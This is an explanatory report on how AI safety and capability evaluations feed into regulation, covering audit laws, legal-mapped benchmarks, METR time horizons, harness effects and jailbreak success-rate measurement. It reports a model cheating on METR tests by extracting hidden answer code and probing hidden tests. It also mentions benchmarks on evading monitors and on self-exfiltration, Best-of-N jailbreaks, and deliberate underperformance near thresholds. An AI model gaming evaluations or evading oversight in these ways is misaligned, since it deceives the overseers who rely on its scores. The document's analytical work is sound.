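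A benchmark can be useful under such a law without a threshold, if outsiders can tell what the company did. But the law's flexibility makes comparison difficult. If one company reports its own cyber benchmark and another reports a public one, the state may not be able to tell from the reports which model gives attackers more help.

The laws that California adopted in September 2026 do not require AI companies to commission audits, despite the CBS headline. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires people who carry out certain AI audits to register from 2029, and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". An executive order has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Companies still have a reason to commission audits, which can reduce their liability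 if their AI causes harm.

These audits examine the controls and processes a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could correctly find that a company ran every test in its published framework, even if the tests were poor measures of the risk. Checking that a company followed a procedure requires much less scientific judgement than checking that the procedure is valid. A reader who sees only that a model "passed an audit" won't know which of these the auditor checked.

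Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on disclosure rather than a required benchmark score. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours. The Illinois law is SB 315. At the federal level, NIST's advice on automated benchmarks is voluntary, and testing requirements have only been proposed. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) mentions the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress that would make them law.

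### From legal text to test question

Legislators have left the choice of benchmark open, so researchers have tried to build tests that match legal rules. AIR-Bench 2024, by Zeng, Yang and colleagues, is the most literal attempt. The team collected eight government regulations from the EU, the US and China, and 16 AI companies' acceptable-use policies. They listed the risks these documents mention, merged those that seemed the same, and sorted them into four levels, with 314 narrow categories at the bottom. They then wrote 5,694 prompts for the categories and used a language model to grade whether each answer went along with the harmful request. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, note that models' results on it vary considerably.

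The early steps in building the benchmark are legal interpretation. Someone has to decide whether an EU ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities and a company's ban on preying on the elderly describe one risk or two. Company policies also aren't law, and companies can rewrite them overnight. The later steps, writing prompts and grading answers, are measurement, so the usual questions about sampling and error apply. The 5,694 prompts come to about 18 per category. Even if a model refuses all 18, the Wilson interval for its failure rate reaches about 18%. That result is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe in that category.

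Most of these rules govern what people and companies do, but AIR-Bench measures whether a model refuses a request, which is easier to test. A model that refuses every request to write a discriminatory job advertisement may still rank applicants unfairly when an employer uses it to sort CVs.

COMPL-AI (2024), by Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, starts from six broad principles behind the AI Act, such as transparency, and fairness and non-discrimination, instead of from prohibitions. The team translated each principle into technical requirements that an engineer could test, then matched the requirements with benchmarks, most of which already existed. They tested 12 language models with the suite and found weaknesses in the models, in areas including robustness and fairness, and in the benchmarks themselves.

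For example, the framework translates "non-discrimination" into "absence of bias", which it then measures with BBQ, among other tests. The first step is an interpretation that lawyers could contest, since discrimination in law usually concerns how someone treats a person rather than which stereotypes a text contains. The second step assumes that BBQ has construct validity as a measure of bias, which the BBQ results of Desai and colleagues give grounds to doubt. A company could therefore get a good score under the AI Act's term "non-discrimination" even though both steps are doubtful.

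MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that makes benchmarks, tried to decide by consensus which hazards AILuminate should cover, rather than starting from any one law. Its members described an early version in IEEE Spectrum in April 2024. The working group, which was open to anyone in the field, began with English-speaking users of a general chat assistant in Western Europe or North America. It considered malicious users, vulnerable users such as children, and ordinary users. The benchmark reports results at three levels, with an overall grade for non-specialists, then a grade for each type of hazard, then details of the tests and sample answers.

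*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the MLCommons benchmark, which covers 12 types of hazard with about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of the prompts while they improve a model, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official grading. Training a model on the practice prompts may raise its practice score, but the model can't memorise answers to prompts it has never seen. It may still learn the style of the questions if the two halves are closely alike, as they must be for the practice to be useful.

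Keeping half the questions hidden protects the score from contamination, but it limits how a regulator can use the result, because a company cannot check the questions on which it did badly. Cost also restricts the options. MLCommons said in IEEE Spectrum that careful human ratings often cost tens of dollars per response. At $20 each, rating 12,000 answers from a single model would cost $240,000, so MLCommons planned to have specialised AI models do most of the grading and people check a sample.

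Of the three benchmarks, AILuminate is closest to something an authority could run on every company's model. But its designers didn't specify which grade satisfies which legal duty, so a regulator that adopted it would have to decide that itself. AIR-Bench and COMPL-AI do match results to legal duties, but the matching is the researchers' own judgment and doesn't bind regulators or courts.

### Coverage of the Code's risks

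Most benchmarks that companies report have no connection with a legal text. Prandi and colleagues measured how much of the EU Code's list of dangerous capabilities and propensities those benchmarks cover. They searched public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks the companies used, and excluded tests of pure coding or mathematical accuracy. They chose five of the rest and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

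The team used a language model to label the questions because there were too many for people to read. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, checking their agreement on a fifth of the sample and settling disagreements by discussion. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the team chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts (kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). Gemini then labelled every question against the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, and could give one question several labels.

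| Item on the Code's list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
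| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

The best-known result is that some items had no questions in any of the six benchmarks. None tests whether a model can evade oversight, copy itself or speed up AI research, abilities that would matter if it escaped its developers' control. Two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them, also had no questions. A second table in the paper gives slightly different totals for some items (106,680 for hallucination, for example), but the same items have zero questions in both.

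Some of the large numbers make coverage look better than it is. Prandi and colleagues' method counts an MMLU history question as a test of hallucination, though they acknowledge that a wrong answer may only mean the model doesn't know the right one. They contrast MMLU with TruthfulQA, most of whose 790 questions are designed to provoke false statements. Their estimate that 88.2% of all the benchmark questions bear on "harmful manipulation", one of the Code's four main risks, is similarly broad because it includes every question on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, directly concern manipulation or deception.

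The check against human experts is also weaker for the rare items. If 31 of 194,955 questions are about offensive cyber skills, a sample of 597 would contain on average about 0.1 of them. The high kappa shows that the language model recognises common categories such as bias, but the experts' sample probably contained too few rare items to show whether the model overlooked many of them. The zeros are still believable, because a model answering an exam question has nobody to evade and nowhere to copy itself, so it would be surprising to find a test of either behaviour in MMLU.

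MMLU's share of the total also calls for caution. *Bench-2-CoP* counts 115,700 MMLU questions, but MMLU's makers describe a benchmark of about 16,000. The larger number equals the size of the whole public download, which includes 99,842 training questions borrowed from other datasets. If Prandi and colleagues counted those, as seems likely, about half of their corpus consists of questions that nobody uses to score a model. This would distort the raw totals, but it couldn't have produced a count of zero for self-replication if the benchmarks had tested for it.

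The team's choice of benchmarks affects the findings most. Their list of tests in company documents includes SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but they left it out of the final six. Including it would have raised the count of 17 for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. They also excluded coding tests, the familiar benchmarks most likely to be relevant to automated AI research. They say they aimed to show what companies publicly offer as evidence, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from specialist organisations. The study is good evidence that the best-known exam-style benchmarks can't support a company's case under the Code, but not evidence that no tests for these risks exist.

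Researchers had already built tests that address all three zeros in the table. RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives AI agents seven research engineering tasks and compares their results with those of human experts. RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into steps such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights out of a secure system. In SHADE-Arena (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an agent must complete an ordinary task and a harmful secret one while another model watches for suspicious behaviour.

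But agent tests create other difficulties for a regulator. Seven tasks are too few for a precise score, however relevant each one is. An agent also needs tools, a computer to work on and many hours of running time, and its result depends on how well the evaluators set all this up. Agents can also be hard to contain. Jefferson Public Radio reports that AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability in 2026. A regulator that runs such tests itself needs secure facilities and people who know how to use them, which a question-and-answer benchmark doesn't require.

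### Do scores inform decisions?

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. Interviewees in all three fields treated scores as a sign of how models compare. Academics generally thought this was good enough for tracking research progress, but people in product and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even when their own organisations had built the benchmarks for a particular task.

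The interviewees complained that benchmarks had unclear goals and did not resemble real use. Both are failures of validity, so the benchmarks' scientific weakness made them useless to these interviewees in practice. A policy adviser who doesn't know what a score measures can't advise a minister on how to respond to it. Hardy and colleagues recommend involving experts in the subject being tested, stating a benchmark's scope openly, and reporting trade-offs instead of a single number.

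The finding rests on 19 interviews, held before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. An official who has only days to decide whether to investigate a company may use a weak benchmark because nothing better is ready, while a policy analyst is free to ignore it. Still, the finding agrees with what Li and colleagues heard from benchmark developers in industry.

The interviews also suggest that comparing models, which people trusted scores to do, is of limited use in law. It helps with Article 51, where the question is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, but much less with Article 55. A company can show that its model is safer than four competitors' models without showing that it reduced the risk to an acceptable level, because all five might be dangerous.

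### Standards for tests and testers

Much of the recent political effort has focused on the people who run the tests. Independent evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies whose models they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in a Jefferson Public Radio story that evaluators feel they have to be careful so that companies will let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for standards that would give evaluators full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

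The new rules partly address this. California will bar registered auditors from covered audits in which a financial or business interest could be expected to impair their objectivity. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. But experience in testing advanced models often comes from working with the few companies that make them, so a strict rule against such ties could leave an authority with few qualified candidates.

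Independence doesn't improve a bad test. To address test quality, Paskov and colleagues propose a separate taskforce of independent researchers within the institutions that the AI Act created. The taskforce would set standards for matters such as sample sizes, checks for contaminated training data and the records that evaluators must keep, and would revise those standards as methods change. Paskov and colleagues warn that a fixed standard could be worse than none, because companies might have to keep using a method that everyone knew was outdated.

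Frequent revision also causes problems for the regulator. A company that began testing in March under one version of a standard will object if the AI Office judges it in June under another, and the scores of two models tested a year apart may not be comparable. The AI Office could decide which version applies to each model when testing starts, and retest a few older models whenever the standard changes. That would keep the rules predictable and the scores comparable, as long as companies keep the older models available and someone pays for the extra tests.

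## How does the way a test is scored change its result?

Two evaluators can give one model the same tasks and report different results if they disagree on what counts as a success, how often the model must succeed or which software it may use. The clearest recent examples come from capability tests rather than safety benchmarks. Capability tests are still relevant to regulators because the EU's AI Act uses capability to determine which models carry extra duties. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, also considers limited capability more important than alignment in limiting the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, at least for current models.

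### How METR turns tasks into hours

METR is best known for the time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve for each model:

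P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is the steepness of the curve. Psychologists use this curve for exams, and in this case ln h is the model's ability and ln t is the task's difficulty. When t = h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. It usually finishes these tasks much faster than the person would. The figures are least certain for the best models. Of the 228 current tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

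### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its interim submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

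| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Suppose a legal duty applied to any model with a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours, a working week. Sol's best estimate would be well below that threshold under METR's usual rule and well above it under either alternative, so the law would also have to specify how to score cheating attempts.

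Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures gives the most cautious estimate of what it can do within the rules. But Sol may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours underestimates its capability. The figure also partly reflects Sol's propensity to cheat, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Counting the attempts as successes credits Sol with hours of engineering when it may only have found the answer. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. If Sol cheated mostly where honest work would have failed, discarding those attempts also removes its likely failures and raises the estimate.

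METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Half the time, or four times in five

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR (2026) puts the 95% interval at 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon falls to 27 minutes. The Decoder reported that the longer horizon was the highest yet recorded, while the shorter one was about the same as for older models. Whether Opus 4.5 was a large advance therefore depended on the required success rate.

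The same curve produces both numbers. The horizon for any success rate p is

T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

and the two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. Extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but nobody should believe that number. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's horizon would come out as zero.

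Even the 80% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In a March note, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The fitted curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. This almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours, but lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR also discovered that it had been fitting all its curves slightly too shallow until March 2026. This generally lowered 80% horizons, so the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 was probably somewhat low.

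The right success threshold depends on who will use the model and for what. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. An attacker may need a much lower rate, because someone trying to break into a computer can run the model many times and see at once which attempt worked. In that case, a threshold of 80% would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

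Repeated attempts help less than they would if each attempt's outcome were independent. With an independent 50% chance per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. But when METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results, so even an attacker who retries many times might complete only about two-thirds of such tasks.

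### The software around the model

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that passes it each task, stores its history and gives it tools. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day, and the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

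With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. The run with the better score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

Astra also ran at maximum reasoning effort for the 62.7% headline score but at a lower setting, "high", for the 99.9%. This hardly affects the comparison, since the scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features.

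OpenAI had already explained the likely cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which is about GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

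OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products use them. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent way to compare models from different companies, and now reports both results. As with standard and tuned prompts, common conditions suit a regulator ranking models, although a common harness can disadvantage a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. The better harness suits a regulator estimating what an attacker could do with Astra.

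Comparing results from the two harnesses causes errors. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score, which news coverage compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement but far from a perfect score.

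### How often people make the request

On safety benchmarks, a common score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. To weight failures by how common each kind of request is, Yu and colleagues use this formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all real requests that fall into a category. The result estimates how often a user's request is both harmful and answered. Yu and colleagues applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They took refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to chatbots.

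| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result, per 100,000 requests | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

Two of the printed results don't follow from the formula. Violence should be about 1.5 × 10⁻³ (153 per 100,000) and sexual content about 9.0 × 10⁻³ (901 per 100,000), which reverses their order. The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, which give 1,150 per 100,000 for sexual content and 120 for violence. The main table therefore seems to have swapped both the refusal rates and the results between the two categories. With either set of refusal rates, users would get answers to sexual requests at least five times as often as to violent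 ones.

The formula provides information that a refusal rate doesn't. Haiku refused more than 80% of requests in every category, but the estimated frequencies for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of about 800. A company that wants to reduce the number of harmful answers should therefore start with sexual content, even though the refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar.

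Yu and colleagues say the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. It does within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but not necessarily for a total. In a counterexample from their appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average across the four categories and the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 83%, so Opus looks slightly safer. But the calibrated failure frequencies add up to about 2.0% of all requests for Opus and 1.4% for Llama. Llama's total is lower because it refused more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common.

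The estimates are rough. The formula assumes that models refuse real requests as often as they refuse benchmark prompts, and that every request they don't refuse gets a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample of users. Prevalence can also change in response to the model, since people who want violent material may move to whichever chatbot provides it.

The formula's most serious omission is severity. It gives the same weight to a sexually explicit story as to an answer that helps someone injure themselves. For self-harm to matter as much as sexual content in Haiku's results, one harmful answer about self-harm would have to be about 800 times as bad as one with sexual content. Many people would accept that ratio if the answer might contribute to a death, but no one can determine from a benchmark score whether they should.

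Yu and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying by severity as well, and illustrate this with copyright claims. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a prevalence of about 1%, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a claim, 3.65 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. Replacing the typical award with a very large one of $2.9 million raises the total to about $1.3 million, although the model's behaviour is the same.

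Exposure can also dominate the result in their illustrative benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for Sol, mainly because the team put OpenAI's share of users at 59% and Anthropic's at 3%. The burden estimate would help a health agency decide which company to contact first. A legal limit on it would be harder to defend, because a company could exceed the limit by gaining customers without changing its model.

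### When two attack success rates can be compared

Tests of a model's safeguards usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer, or one attack more effective, than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these claims are unsupported. They consider a comparison justified when the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

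The number of attempts often breaks the first condition. In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues reported that their own attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2, while a rival method succeeded on 31%. But they generated 392 responses per request for their own attack and selected the most promising, and for the rival they generated only one. If a single response has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K independent responses is

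1 − (1 − p)^K

so an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 responses with a probability of 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times to a small version of Llama 2, without any attack and at a setting that makes responses more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attacks had succeeded on 88% of requests to the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent success may have come from trying repeatedly.

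The requests themselves can also make a success rate misleading. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable, so a model that answered them was often doing nothing wrong.

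Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can create a difference between equally safe models. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that attackers can each break 50% of the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. One model gets a reported rate of 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model's responses, and 90% and 30% on the second's. An overall accuracy figure for the judge would not reveal the problem.

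Automatic judges can differ widely in how many successful attacks they count. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared them with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for this task recognised 97.4% of the successful attacks, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were false alarms, so it counted about 17% more successes than the humans did. Three general chat models raised fewer false alarms on the whole, but recognised only between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks. A company could make a model look many times safer by choosing the judge that missed the most attacks.

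Correcting for these errors can reverse a ranking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined Best-of-N, an attack that varies a request at random until a response appears to comply. More attempts give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks in one comparison, and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that were right. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore successes that the judge missed. If evaluators know both error rates for the model and attack in question, and count one response per request, they can correct for both kinds of error:

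α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both of the models with reported rates of 46% and 60%. To get the error rates, people have to grade a sample of responses from each model.

### Technical choices and judgments about risk

Some scoring choices are technical, because evidence can show that one option is better. METR, for example, compared several curves by hiding groups of tasks and checking how well each curve predicted the results on them. The most accurate curve used the same steepness for every model. Evaluators can also measure a judge's errors by comparing its grades with human ones.

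Technical choices can still decide whether a regulation covers a model. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done well on a few of them. METR considers either set of tasks reasonable. If the legal threshold were eight hours, the choice of set would determine whether the model was covered, so a regulator should choose the set before anyone sees the results.

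Other choices are judgments about acceptable risk. Data can show how often a model succeeds in one attempt or in 392, but not how persistent an attacker the public should be protected against. Data also can't settle how much worse an answer about self-harm is than a sexual one. Defining success can involve such a judgment too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts "partially successful" attacks as successes when it converts human grades to yes or no. That is sensible if half of a dangerous recipe is already too much, but too strict if the missing half is the difficult part.

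Many testing choices involve both technical and policy questions. Engineers can find out which harness gets the best performance from a model, and security experts can estimate how many attackers could build that harness. The authority should decide whether to regulate the model as the typical user finds it or as the most skilled attacker might use it. If it leaves that choice to the company that runs the test, the company also decides how much risk the public will bear.

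## Which measured variable should stand for risk?

A regulator has to estimate the risk of an attack before it happens, so it must rely on a proxy it can measure. Five such proxies are the compute used to train a model, the model's score on capability tests, its propensity for harmful behaviour, the uplift it gives people in an experiment, and the number of people who use it.

It helps to write out how a model adds to deliberate misuse. Suppose people make A attempts at some harmful act with the model, and the model helps in a share h of them. Their chance of success is p₁ with its help and p₀ without it, and each success does damage D. The expected extra damage is then

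A × h × (p₁ − p₀) × D

An uplift trial estimates p₁ − p₀, and a test of refusals estimates h. The number of users is a rough guide to A, though most users attempt nothing harmful. A capability score is evidence about p₁ but not p₀. Compute is less direct evidence about p₁, because it only indicates how capable a model is likely to be. None of these five variables measures D.

| Variable | Link to harm | Cost of measuring it | A model it would misclassify |
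|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More compute usually means more capability | Very low, because developers track it anyway | DeepSeek-V3, a capable model trained on relatively few chips |
| Capability score | A capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands | Low for exam questions, higher for agent tasks | A mediocre all-rounder that is exceptional at cyberattacks |
| Propensity score | A willing or deceptive model turns capability into harm | Moderate, because people must check the grading | A polite model whose safeguards an attacker can strip out |
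| Measured uplift | It estimates the attacker's advantage directly | Very high: months of work with many volunteers | An agent that attacks with almost no human involvement |
| Number of users | Small effects add up over many people | Low for the company that runs the service | A model that a few attackers run on their own machines |

### Training compute

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the company.

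Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to estimate the number of operations. One uses the design of the model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active at each step, and D is the number of training tokens, or fragments of text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

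The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of top speed, a cluster of that size would cross the threshold in about 18 days. A cloud company could check the estimate without seeing the model. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, which doesn't matter for Llama 3.1 405B but could determine whether a model at 8 × 10²⁴ operations crosses the threshold.

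Compute is the only one of the five variables that a company can state before the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best metric currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it is available early, it correlates with capabilities and risks, and outsiders can check it. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study of the same name, so the two works aren't independent endorsements.

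Compute correlates only weakly with the capabilities regulators most want to predict. Erben and colleagues note that it weakly predicts performance averaged over many tasks and is unreliable for predicting performance on an individual task. A regulator can therefore learn almost nothing from a compute figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ about whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, and companies now get some of their gains from final training stages that use less compute, or from letting the model reason for longer when someone uses it.

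It is also hard to predict how many models the threshold will cover. The team's forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ operations. The team recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, which would have excluded Llama 3.1 405B, so that the authorities could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Act still used 10²⁵ after its amendment in July 2026.

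### A score for general capability

The study by Erben and colleagues is one of six on general-purpose models that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, released in October 2025. Outside experts wrote the studies to inform how the Act is applied. The studies are not Commission policy, and each carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

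The proposal to combine benchmarks by principal components comes from this collection. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, tried it on 33 models and four benchmarks, covering exam questions, graduate-level science, hard mathematics and programming. With each benchmark scored from 0 to 1, the result was

S = 2.60x + 3.27g + 2.30m + 1.98p − 5.25

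where S is the combined score and the letters stand for a model's results on MMLU-Pro (x, exam questions), GPQA-diamond (g, science), MATH-level-5 (m, mathematics) and HumanEval (p, programming).

After the team adjusted for differences in spread, the four benchmarks had almost equal weight, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same way. The team set the threshold at the score of a reference model, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustration. The authority would choose the reference model, and the team noted that a stronger one would have been more realistic by July 2025.

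This score and the compute threshold classify some real models differently. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, so it is a systemic-risk model by compute but not by capability. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama. If those chips were about as fast as Meta's and ran for as long, V3 took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold. On that estimate, the compute threshold would include the weaker model and leave out the stronger one. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the capability score fits the law's definition better here.

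But a capability score can be badly wrong in ways that a compute figure can't. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, ranked 31st of the 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. In the results table, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73% on the hard mathematics questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. The 73% is probably one of the entries the team estimated statistically because the data were missing. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures, and say a real one would have to be much more rigorous.

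Models that score near the threshold pose a further difficulty, because their developers have an obvious reason to make them underperform on the tests. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just under the threshold, and about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond would have raised it to GPT-4o's level. To prevent deliberate underperformance, the proposal relies partly on reputation, since customers see the same scores, and partly on the authority's right to rerun the tests and use its own result if it is substantially higher.

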